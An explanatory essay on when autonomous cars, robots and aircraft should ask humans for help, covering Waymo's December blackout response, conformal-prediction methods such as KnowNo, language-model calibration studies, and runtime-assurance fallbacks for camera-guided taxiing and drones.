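The rule also seems safe for a fleet as long as the cars need help independently of one another. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars is waiting for an answer 1% of the time. On average, ten cars are waiting, and the chance that 30 or more are waiting at once is less than one in a million. A company prepared to help 30 cars at once would seem to have a generous margin. But this calculation doesn't apply in a blackout, when hundreds of cars meet dark traffic lights within the same hour. The blackout is a common cause of their requests for help, as rain can be a common cause of errors in a drone's height sensors.

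Human drivers are less likely to all stop at once because they make different decisions from one another. At a traffic light that has lost power, some hesitate, some wave others through and some drive on too boldly. Cars running the same software tend to respond to a situation in the same way. This consistency is valuable when the response is right, but if the cars all wait, they can block a whole district.

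Stopped cars also cause more cars to stop. If each request blocks traffic in a way that leads to R further requests on average, and R is below 1, the original requests multiply to

total requests = original requests / (1 − R).

With R at 0.5, 100 original requests become 200, and with R at 0.9 they become 1,000. If R reaches 1, the total keeps growing until someone clears the streets or the company takes cars out of service. R rises as traffic gets denser, which may be why Waymo's cars coped in the early afternoon but not in the evening.

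The event that strands a fleet can also disrupt the response. The blackout that darkened the traffic lights also cut power to Waymo's facilities, and crews sent to retrieve cars have to drive through the same traffic jam. A company planning for a surge in requests should not assume that depots, phone lines and roads will work normally.

A fleet-wide monitor can detect a shared cause much sooner than a monitor in each car. To a single car, a dark traffic light looks like an isolated fault. But if a company normally receives ten requests an hour from its cars about dark lights and then receives 40 in ten minutes, a blackout is by far the most likely explanation. Waymo told the commission that it has since set up internal alerts for such increases. An alert at 5 p.m. on 20 December could have led Waymo to suspend service most of an hour earlier, when fewer cars were stuck.

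### When the assistant is wrong

Pressure to clear a queue can also make assistants' answers less accurate. Suppose that one request in 100 comes from a car that should not cross, and that assistants who take two minutes per request miss one in 20 of these dangers. Ten assistants then answer 300 requests an hour and wrongly approve a crossing about once every seven hours. If they take one minute per request, they can answer 600 an hour. But if rushing makes them miss one in five of the dangers, they wrongly approve a crossing every 50 minutes, eight times as often.

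Assistants may also get used to saying yes, much as people come to ignore alarms that are usually false (the cry-wolf effect). When 99 of 100 requests deserve approval, someone who approves everything is right 99% of the time. A company could check for this by mixing in recorded scenes where the right answer is no and counting how many the assistants reject.

A wrong answer from the remote assistant does less harm if the car can reject it. If the car simply obeys, the assistant's mistakes replace its own. If the car moves only when the software and the assistant both judge the crossing safe, it enters a dangerous crossing only when both miss the danger. If the software misses one danger in ten and the assistant misses one in 20, both would miss one in 200, provided their errors were independent. They often won't be, because the assistant sees the road through the car's cameras. Fog or glare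 that hides an approaching lorry from the software may hide it from the assistant too.

Letting the software reject an assistant's advice also leaves more cars stuck, because it may reject good advice. Smith suggests this may explain the December jams. The assistants may have been in contact with the cars but unable to suggest anything the software would accept.

At the March hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's legislature, asked how Waymo could justify relying on operators in the Philippines to assess an emergency in San Francisco. The distance delays each message by only a fraction of a second, which matters little when a question takes two minutes to answer. Lack of local knowledge is a more serious concern, because an assistant in another country, or in Michigan, may not know that a street is the fire engines' route to a burning substation, and the cameras may not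 show it.

### Whether cars should ask less or more

Waymo responded to the blackout mainly by reducing how often its cars request remote assistance. It can now mark a region as blacked out and send this information to the fleet. Cars at dark traffic lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to product director Chinmay Jain (quoted in Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

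A calculation explains why the extra information helps. When the cameras detect no lit lamp, either the traffic light has no power or a lamp is lit and the cameras have missed it. Suppose that on an ordinary day one light in 10,000 has no power, and that the cameras miss a lit lamp once in 10,000 times. The two explanations are then about equally likely, so the car has good reason to ask. In an area where half the lights have lost power, the odds that the light is really out are

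(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.0001) = 10,000 to 1.

The camera picture is the same in both cases, but in the blackout the car hardly needs a person to interpret it.

But the outage mark must be up to date. Suppose that power has returned to 95% of the lights and that low sun makes the cameras miss one lit lamp in 100. The odds that an apparently dark light is really out then fall to about 5 to 1, so roughly one in six is working and may be red. The electricity company's forecasts were wrong on the day, so Waymo would do better to update the mark from what its cars observe at each junction than from the predicted end of the outage.

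There are good reasons for cars to ask for confirmation less often. A car that can decide by itself keeps working when the network fails, and each request it avoids leaves an assistant free for a harder case. Waymo's cars handled most dark traffic lights without serious delay, which suggests that many of the confirmations were unnecessary.

The argument for asking assistants more often is that a blackout affects more than the traffic lights. Police officers may direct traffic by hand, pedestrians are harder to see without street lamps, and human drivers may not take turns. A car that crosses when it shouldn't can kill someone, while one that waits usually only causes a delay. A mistaken instruction to the whole fleet can also affect hundreds of cars at once, whereas an assistant's wrong answer normally affects one.

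The better choice depends on how long the answer will take. A car should ask if

crash probability that asking removes × harm of a crash > expected wait × harm per minute of blocking the road.

Suppose a serious crash does as much harm as blocking a lane for a million minutes, and asking would prevent one crash in a million crossings. Asking is then worth a wait of up to one minute. A 30-minute wait is worthwhile only if asking prevents at least 30 crashes in a million crossings. Each minute of blocking does much more harm when an ambulance is behind the car.

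A fixed threshold for requesting help will therefore be wrong either on quiet days or in emergencies. The company could instead send each car the current waiting time, so that cars request help freely when assistants are idle and only at the most doubtful junctions when they are busy. If a crossing is too risky to attempt alone and the queue is long, the car should turn onto another road or park before it reaches the junction. Once it is out of the way, even a half-hour wait may be a problem only for the passenger.

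### What regulators and the city asked for

California's Public Utilities Commission and Department of Motor Vehicles regulate robotaxis, and San Francisco has little power over them. At a commission conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its stalled cars had obstructed first responders, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. Waymo refused to disclose how many times its cars had stopped, claiming the number was a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company for refusing. Waymo released the figure on 30 January.

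In the same filing, Waymo opposed a required response time for customer support. It argued that staffing and response times will vary as fleets grow and cars solve more problems without help, and that a fixed standard would hinder innovation. The proposed standard concerned passengers, not fire crews, but Waymo's record on the first-responder hotline weakens its case for flexibility. Mahmood contrasted the wait of about 50 minutes with "the 30 seconds that the law requires". He also cited a new state law that lets first responders tell robotaxis to keep out of an emergency area.

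Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues that the blackout shows a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A limit on the average response time would do little good, because a company that answered quickly for the rest of the year could still meet it after one disastrous evening. A limit that also applied during a simulated surge, with hundreds of cars requesting help at once and part of the phone network down, would be harder to meet but far more useful. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for planning that covers overwhelmed assistants, lost communications and blocked roads.

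Officials made stronger demands after the July gridlock. One city supervisor proposed fining companies whose cars interfere with emergency operations (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). Lurie, who had championed the industry, asked the state for a working override system and more openness before, during and after big events. He wanted companies to "prove it before you deploy it" (Barmann, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, 2026). Later in July, Congressman Kevin Mullin announced a federal bill on how automated vehicles handle power outages and other abnormal conditions, according to KQED. Lurie backed the proposal (DiFeliciantonio, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, 2026).

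Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events, including World Cup matches and the Super Bowl. This record suggests a large crowd alone does not strand its cars. A convincing test would therefore need to combine a large crowd with closed roads and a failing phone network, as happened on 4 July.

Some residents want robotaxis off the streets during large events. Smith told ABC7 that this could work in the short term but not permanently, because people such as night-shift cleaners and emergency-room staff still have to travel. A less drastic option would be to limit the number of cars in the affected area, which a company could base on how many it can free in time. If ten assistants can answer 50 requests in ten minutes, and the city allows a lane to be blocked for at most ten minutes, the company should keep no more than 50 cars where a single event could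 stop them all.

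## A robot that asks a person when its options are unclear

Waymo's cars contact an assistant when their software is not confident enough, so someone has to decide how much confidence is enough. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method called KnowNo for setting that level from examples. A language model suggests next steps for a robot, which acts alone if only one step remains plausible and asks a person if several do. KnowNo limits how often the robot chooses wrongly on average, but only under assumptions that may not hold when the robot is degraded.

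### From an instruction to a list of options

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo handles the instruction in five steps:

1. Vision software lists the objects on the counter in words.
2. The language model writes four different next steps, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
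3. The program shuffles the options, labels them A to E and asks the model for the letter of the correct one. It reads off the probability that the model assigns to each letter.
4. It discards the options whose probability is below a threshold.
5. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, a person chooses from the remaining options or stops the robot.

The letters matter because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead of letters, a simulated robot asked for help with every instruction that contained a vague number, such as "a few blocks". When they scored letters, it asked in 79% of cases.

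Before each movement, KnowNo decides whether to ask for help, so it cannot detect a bowl slipping from the gripper halfway to the microwave. That requires a failure detector that runs during the movement.

### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

A rule such as "act if the model is 90% confident" gives no control over the error rate, because the model may be wrong far more often than its confidence implies. Conformal prediction measures the problem on calibration examples, which are cases where a person has marked the correct option. (Despite the name, these examples do not make the model's confidence calibrated.) Each example gets a score:

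score = 1 − p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The score is 0.05 if the model gave that option 95%, and 0.90 if it gave it only 10%.

The designer chooses an acceptable error rate ε and sorts the N scores from smallest to largest. The threshold q is the score at rank

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

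With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.75, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.25. Suppose the model gives 0.55 to heating the plastic bowl, 0.30 to heating the metal one, and 0.10 and 0.05 to two other options. Two options remain, so the robot asks. If the probabilities were 0.80, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, it would act without asking.

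The guarantee follows from counting. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is no higher than the threshold if it takes one of the lowest 90 places, which has a probability of 90%. A score of at most 0.75 means that the correct option has a probability of at least 0.25, so the robot keeps it. In general,

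probability that the correct option is kept ≥ ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ / (N + 1) ≥ 1 − ε.

If the correct option is among those kept, the robot either carries it out or shows it to a person who can choose it. The probability of a correct choice is therefore at least 1 − ε, provided the person answers correctly.

This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model gives many correct options a low probability, which raises the threshold, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, the robot still met its target but needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

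If each step has a separate 90% guarantee and errors are independent, all the steps of a three-step task go right only 73% of the time. KnowNo therefore scores each calibration task by its worst step, the one where the correct option had the lowest probability, and applies the resulting threshold at every step.

A low error rate requires many examples. The rank cannot exceed N, so N must be at least 1/ε − 1. An error rate of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 examples, and one in a million requires at least 999,999. Ren and colleagues took about 1.5 hours to label 400 single-step examples. At that speed, labeling a million would take about 3,750 hours.

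### What the 2023 experiments found

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with several simpler methods. Simple Set adds options, from most to least probable, until their total probability exceeds the target success rate. In the bowl example, with a target of 90%, it would keep three options instead of two. No Help always carries out the most probable option.

In simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls. Each method had 200 trials for each of three kinds of ambiguity, and KnowNo came closest overall to the target success rate of 85%. It asked for help in 18% of tasks with unusual names for objects or colours, 69% of those with vague directions and 79% of those with vague numbers.

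In tests on real hardware, one robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which it knew, and a mobile robot fetched, stored and threw away items in an office kitchen. The researchers adjusted Simple Set to choose correct plans as often as KnowNo, so they could compare how much help each needed.

| Task and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
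|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food, No Help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, No Help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo and Simple Set each had 50 trials in the sorting task. KnowNo narrowly met its planning targets and needed less help than Simple Set, but a robot that asks for help in 92% of trials saves its owner little attention. The guarantee covers only the choice of a plan. The kitchen robot's arm carried out only about 86% of movements successfully, so the robot completed 76% of its tasks, below the 85% target.

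Some correct plans were lucky guesses. In one kitchen trial, the robot was told to put the soda in the drawer, but there were two drawers. KnowNo kept only the top drawer as an option because the language model was biased towards top drawers, and that happened to be the one the person wanted.

### Fewer unnecessary questions

In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) tried to improve the reasoning that comes before the threshold. A person marks the valid options in a few hundred tasks, and the language model explains why they are valid. When the robot receives a new instruction, it retrieves the three most similar tasks, and the model uses their explanations as a guide. The researchers tested the method with GPT-4 on 200 household tasks, many of them involving safety, with a target of 85%.

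| Method | Intended option included | Asked for help | Asked although the task was clear | Overconfident or wrong when it did not ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning with conformal prediction | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning alone | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The last column is a share of only the cases in which the robot was certain. Introspective planning did best when the model named the valid options directly, without conformal prediction, but that version has no guarantee. With conformal prediction, its main advantage over KnowNo was that it asked far fewer unnecessary questions.

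Conformal prediction can also minimise the wrong quantity. It is designed to keep the average number of options small, but people care how often the robot interrupts them. The average is the same whether two cases have one and four options or two and three. But a robot that asks whenever it has more than one option interrupts once in the first pair and twice in the second. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) therefore limits both the error rate and the rate of requests for help. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024), an uncertain robot first has its team plan again in a different order, and asks a human operator only if that does not resolve the uncertainty.

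Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. Their robot's learned policy proposes ten sequences of movements, and a second model predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, describes these outcomes and rates how well they fit the instruction. The options also include "none of the above". If several options remain after the rating, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and correct its movement, and later trains on the correction.

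Yuan and colleagues also changed the score so that the robot must keep every acceptable option, rather than at least one as in KnowNo. If a request could refer to either of two drawers, their robot should therefore ask which one the person means.

The researchers calibrated the system on 80 examples and tested it on 40, with a target success rate of 85%. One task was to put a cup into one of two bins. With ambiguous instructions, the policy alone succeeded in 35% of trials, and an earlier method that never asked raised this to 50%. Clarifying questions raised it to 65%, and training on human corrections raised it to 80%. With clear instructions, the final success rate was 90%, so the average across both kinds of instruction was 85%. This matches the target, but 34 successes in 40 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 71% to 93%. The system fell slightly short of its target in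 the other two tasks, which required more precise contact between objects.

### How well planning models know when to ask

A robot that uses conformal prediction can make up for its model's poor confidence estimates only by asking more questions. If the model's confidence is the same in easy and hard cases, no threshold can separate them.

Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, tested methods for deciding when a robot should ask, using 1,000 kitchen tasks, each in a clear and an ambiguous version. A robot told to pour coffee into "a mug" should ask which one if there are several, but it should not ask which appliance makes toast. KnowNo and two other conformal methods all did poorly, and the researchers concluded that the probabilities inside language models are likely a poor measure of uncertainty. The tests used GPT-4 and older or smaller models.

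Newer models have the same weakness. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six models 6,069 instructions that a robot should question or decline, each with a picture of the scene. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, questioned or declined 39.0% of them. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google designed for planning robot tasks, did so for 16.5%. When an instruction could refer to several objects, the models questioned it only 2.6% of the time on average and usually picked one of the objects. In the GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning effort made the problem worse.

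On a subset of 1,000 instructions, explicitly telling the Gemini robotics model that it could ask or decline raised the rate at which it did so from 18% to 91%. But every instruction in the test called for a question or refusal, so a robot that refused everything would have scored 100%. The result does not show whether the new prompt also makes the robot question clear instructions. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested robots that answer questions about their surroundings and found only superficial gains from prompting, larger models and extra training. The models relied more on the wording of a question than on visual input.

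A model's stated confidence can be even less informative. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, asked six open vision-language models why a simulated arm had failed at a task. One model reported a confidence of 50 out of 100 for every failed grasp, and another reported 100, even when its answer was "cannot be determined". One model chose that answer 100% of the time when it was last in the list, but only 3 to 6% of the time when it was first. KnowNo's shuffling spreads this bias across the options but does not remove it.

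In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) report that the learned policies that control a robot's movements are also miscalibrated. They reduced the error by combining the model's confidence across several wordings of the same instruction, and by correcting that confidence separately for each component of the movement. The first method takes extra computing time, and the second needs examples with known results.

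### An average, not a promise for each case

A robot that meets a 90% guarantee on average could be right in every easy case and in only half of the hard ones, if one case in five is hard. In a test by Liang and colleagues, KnowNo almost exactly met its 85% target, but it acted without asking in only about 45 of 200 cases, and in about 16 of those it was overconfident or wrong. The person's answers in the other cases kept the average up. An owner who reads "85%" as the robot's reliability when it acts alone would trust it too much.

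On the mixed set of tasks, 7% of KnowNo's lists included an unsafe option, compared with 64% on a set of only safety-critical tasks. The success rate on the safety-critical set was still 83%. A designer can calibrate a separate threshold for dangerous tasks, but this requires enough examples and a reliable way to recognise such tasks.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the true rate for a particular set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and a stricter threshold, so that 99% of such sets would meet the target. To meet a target of 85% this way, the designer has to aim for about 89%, which makes the robot ask more questions.

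### When the robot or its surroundings change

The counting argument fails if new cases do not resemble the calibration examples. Suppose the only bowl on the counter is metal, but a smear on the lens makes the vision software report it as plastic. The language model scores heating the bowl at 0.97, and the robot puts metal in the microwave without asking. The calibration examples all came from a clean camera, so the threshold does not account for this error. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes a correct description of the scene.

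If 5% of cases become unfamiliar and the robot gets all of them wrong, an error rate of 10% rises to about 15%. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a more cautious limit:

highest error rate = ε + [N / (N + 1)] × (2d − d²).

Here d is the total variation distance, the smallest share of cases that one would have to replace to turn the old mix into the new one. With 99 examples and d at 5%, the limit is almost 20%. The actual loss is often smaller. In *C-GRPO* (2026), a study of language models rather than robots, a model calibrated on school mathematics stayed well above its theoretical minimum on much harder science questions. But a robot cannot calculate either limit without knowing d, and it cannot tell from a dirty lens how many cases have changed.

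The most direct fix is to recalibrate with examples from the new conditions. Yuan and colleagues do this after each round of training, because training changes the robot's movements. For KnowNo, collecting 400 new labels takes 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and about 4 hours for longer ones. Until recalibration is finished, the robot has no valid guarantee, so it should ask every time. Recalibration can't restore information that the camera no longer captures. If the lens were badly smeared, the new threshold would make the robot ask about almost everything, and it would be easier to clean the lens.

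Designers can instead prepare for a limited shift in advance. To keep the error rate at 10% when up to 5% of cases may change, they can calibrate for a 5% error rate by using the 95th smallest of 99 scores instead of the 90th. The robot then asks more often even if nothing has changed, and the protection fails if the shift is larger than they assumed. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) tested such a method with a target of 80%. The robust version met the target, but the ordinary version was already cautious enough to meet it in that test.

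A third approach adjusts the threshold during operation. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) points out that a robot's data form a time series whose distribution can change, which invalidates the standard method. In a simple online version, the robot updates its threshold after each case:

new threshold = old threshold + step × (miss − ε),

where "miss" is 1 if the robot discarded the correct option and 0 if it kept it. With ε at 0.1 and a step of 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success lowers it by 0.005. The threshold is therefore stable when one case in ten is a miss. After four misses in a row, it would rise from 0.75 to 0.93, and the robot would keep any option with a probability of at least 0.07.

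This repair needs no estimate of the shift, but the robot has to make mistakes and find out about them before it becomes more careful. When it acts without asking, people might not tell it that it chose the wrong bowl. A separate camera monitor could respond sooner by making the robot ask about everything as soon as the picture deteriorates.

### When the person may be wrong

KnowNo's guarantee depends on the person always choosing correctly. If a robot asks for help in 60% of tasks and the person answers wrongly 5% of the time, the success rate can drop from 90% to 87%. This estimate excludes the effects of delays and rushed answers when the people helping are overloaded.

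Pathak and Krishna included such mistakes in a rule for when a robot that has just failed should ask about the cause. They measured costs in units of one repeated attempt. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. The simulated person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs are

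acting: 11 − 10p

asking: 6 − 1.5p.

The robot should therefore ask if p is below about 0.59. The limit would be 0.70 if the person were always right, so the robot should ask less often when the person's answers are unreliable. The rule must use the robot's measured accuracy, because its stated confidence is uninformative. None of the six models followed the rule when left to decide whether to ask, and one asked every time, whether the penalty for a question was 1 or 10.

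The wording of the person's answer also affected accuracy. One model's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% when the simulated person described what had happened (for example, that the object kept sliding out of the fingers) instead of using the exact words of the listed options. Two of the four models tested this way had little trouble. KnowNo largely avoids the problem by having the person choose from a list, but the list doesn't help much if the person wants something that isn't on it.

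Sometimes the robot can find the answer without asking anyone. In the same simulation, a simple program identified the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time from the force sensors in the wrist and gripper, while the best program using camera images did so 55% of the time. When given the force readings as ten lines of text, four of the six vision-language models did better than always guessing the most common cause, though the best was right only 54% of the time.

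## An aircraft that taxis by camera and keeps a way to stop

A moving vehicle needs a safe plan while it waits for an answer, whereas a kitchen robot can stand still. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a controller for vehicles whose learned vision system can fail while they are moving, and tests it on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. The controller accepts a command only if the aircraft could still brake to a stop on the runway without the camera.

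### A simple controller that supervises a capable one

The design builds on the Simplex architecture, which engineers originally used to try out new control software safely. Simplex combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that switches from the first to the second in time to keep the system safe. Engineers call this general kind of supervision runtime assurance.

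Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not. The system runs the fast program and then checks whether its output is in order, a check that takes little time. If the output is wrong or late, the system uses the slow program, so the final list is always correct even when the fast program fails.

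A steering command is harder to check because there may be no single correct answer. Sha's solution checks only whether the simple controller could still rescue the vehicle after the command. The Boeing 777 applies this principle. It has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one based on the older, simpler control laws of the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

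### Recoverable states and the switching rule

A state is recoverable if the simple controller can take over from there and keep the vehicle within its safety limits afterwards. For a vehicle heading towards a hazard, the state is its distance from the hazard and its speed. If the simple controller can only brake, the state is recoverable when that distance is at least the stopping distance, calculated as for the car in fog: speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking).

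At 5 metres per second, with a half-second delay and braking at 1 metre per second per second, the vehicle travels 2.5 metres before the brakes act and another 12.5 metres while braking to a stop. The switch must come at least 15 metres before the hazard. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) applies the same formula, with an added margin, to a warehouse robot. The robot needs 0.95 metres to stop, so it should not carry out a command to drive on, even one issued with high confidence, if only 0.8 metres of floor is known to be clear.

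The monitor also has to allow for what happens before its next check, so its switching rule is to pass on a command only if every state the command could lead to by then is recoverable. Suppose it checks once a second and the vehicle is 25 metres from the hazard, moving at 5 metres per second.

- If the capable controller asks to hold the speed, the vehicle will be 20 metres away at the next check and need 15 to stop, so the monitor allows the command.
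- If it asks to accelerate by 1 metre per second every second, the vehicle will be 19.5 metres away at 6 metres per second and need 21, so the simple controller takes over.

At 19 metres, even holding the speed would leave only 14, so the simple controller must brake at once.

For machines with more complicated movements, engineers can often prove only part of the recoverable set, so the simple controller takes over earlier than necessary. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge the set by giving a mobile robot several verified controllers and choosing among them during operation. For example, a robot that can no longer stop before an obstacle may still be able to steer around it. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults, and it protected the robot from errors by a controller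 trained by imitation.

### Planning a stop that does not need the camera

The switching rule requires the monitor to know the vehicle's state, which it may not know once the camera system fails. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone therefore have the controller plan the stop while the camera still works. They use model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. In the taxiing simulation, it repeats the following procedure every second:

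1. It takes the camera system's estimate and assumes that the true position may differ by up to 1.3 metres and the true heading by up to 7 degrees.
2. It makes a normal plan and a fallback plan for the next few seconds. The fallback may use the aircraft's measured speed but not the camera.
3. It accepts a fallback plan only if the aircraft would end up stopped on the runway for every position and heading within those errors.
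4. It gives both plans the same first command and carries that out.

If the monitor raises an alarm a second later, the aircraft has already completed the first step of the fallback plan and can continue with the rest without a new position estimate. Once stopped, it is in what the researchers call a recovery set, a set of states in which a simple rule (here, holding the brakes on) keeps the machine safe without the failed sensor.

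The assumed errors restrict where the aircraft can taxi. The simulated runway extends 6 metres on each side of the centre line. If the aircraft needs 15 metres to stop, as in the earlier example, a heading error of 7 degrees carries it 1.8 metres sideways. Adding the position error of 1.3 metres, it could stop 3.1 metres further out than planned. When its estimated heading is straight ahead, its estimated position must therefore be within 2.9 metres of the centre line. Tolerating larger errors would force the aircraft to stay closer to the centre, while tolerating only smaller ones would trigger more stops.

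A drone simulation shows why a controller has to plan for its fallback during normal operation. The drone had to cross a road, and its only safe response to losing its vision was to land on either side. The controller slowed the drone and kept the near side within reach until it found a path that could end on the far side. A comparison controller looked for a landing place only after the vision failed, and the drone came down on the road.

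### Setting the alarm from a hundred trial runs

The monitor has to detect when the camera estimate is wrong by more than the controller can tolerate. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone trained a second network to reconstruct normal data, here runway images taken on clear mornings, and used its reconstruction error as an anomaly score, as Moore and Sawyer did for the leaking robot arm.

A high score shows that an image is unusual, but not how far off the position estimate is. The researchers therefore set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, using trial runs in which they knew the aircraft's true position. Images within a run resemble one another and aren't independent examples, so they took only one score from each run with a camera failure, at the moment the error first exceeded the tolerance.

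If 39 trial runs contain a failure and the designer accepts a 10% risk of missing the next one, the alarm sounds when the score exceeds the third-lowest of the 39. By the same counting argument as for the kitchen robot, a new failure falls below this threshold with a probability of 3/40, or 7.5%. In general,

probability of missing a failure ≤ δ + 1 / (n + 1) + shift,

where δ is the risk setting, n is the number of trial runs with a failure, and "shift" is the total variation distance between failures in the trials and failures in use. If the shift is zero, a limit of 5% requires at least 20 recorded failures, and a limit of 1% requires at least 100. With fewer, the only way to meet the limit is to sound the alarm all the time.

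The researchers tested the system in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, with the aircraft taxiing at about 5 metres per second. They had trained the camera network on 40,000 images from clear mornings. Every run began in clear conditions. In about a third of the runs, one of seven disturbances, such as darkness, rain, snow or motion blur, began after 13 to 19 seconds. In an initial set of 20 runs without the fallback, the aircraft left the runway every time it began to rain.

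The monitor was calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900 others. The share of failures it missed stayed within the chosen limit at every setting, and it raised almost no false alarms even with the limit at 5%. With the limit at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. In over 80% of the runs that ended in a stop, the aircraft would otherwise have left the runway. Most of the other stops presumably followed real camera errors that would not have caused an accident.

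A limit of 10% is still far too weak for a real aircraft. If the camera system failed once in 1,000 hours, the guarantee would allow one undetected failure every 10,000 hours. The strictest level of functional safety allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. To meet that standard by calibration alone, at the same failure rate, the designer would need to record about 100,000 camera failures.

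Better anomaly scores would reduce unnecessary stops but not the number of examples needed. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a different approach for landing aircraft, in which a vision network estimates its own error for each image. The estimates were well calibrated in tests, but in unfamiliar weather the network could be wrong about both the runway and its own error.

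### When the monitor itself is slow

A vision system can work perfectly and still guide a drone to a landing pad that is on fire. Recognising such a danger may require a large language model, which can take several seconds to answer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) splits the work between a fast check and a slow one.

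For the fast check, a program describes the scene in words, and a small language model converts the description into a list of numbers. If the list is unlike any from the drone's earlier flights, the program raises an alarm. The large model then classifies the unusual object as dangerous or not and, if it is dangerous, selects a fallback. Meanwhile, the drone follows a path from which it can still reach every fallback it had when the alarm sounded, which usually makes it slow down.

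In simulation, the drone had two alternative landing areas, and the researchers allowed the language model 1.5 seconds to answer. In all 500 scenarios, the drone reached the area the model chose. The 2023 method, which does not account for this delay, succeeded in 23% of cases, and a planner that looked for an alternative only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%.

These figures show that the options remained available, but they don't measure how well the model chose. In a separate test on written descriptions of flights, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous situations and in 10% of unusual but harmless ones.

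The method also depends on a reliable upper limit for the delay. On the real drone's computer, the two parts of the fast check took about 0.05 seconds in total. Answers over the internet took an average of 3.1 seconds from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 seconds from GPT-4. At 2.5 metres per second, a drone would fly about 8 metres during the first wait and 47 during the second. If the designer allowed only the average time, many answers would arrive after a fallback was no longer available. The researchers don't specify what the drone should do when no answer comes in time. A sensible default would be the fallback that is safe in the most situations, such as landing in an empty field.

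The fast check also raises false alarms. In the written tests, the researchers set its threshold so that about 5% of ordinary observations triggered it. At ten observations a second, that would be one false alarm every two seconds on average, although similar images would produce them in clusters. A drone with this threshold would spend much of its flight slowing down, so it would need a threshold that triggers less often or a much wider record of ordinary flights.

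### Flight tests with gradual correction

Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to another. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts this with safety filters, which change a command only as much as safety requires. An abrupt switch is simpler to verify, but it can disrupt a manoeuvre that needed only a small correction.

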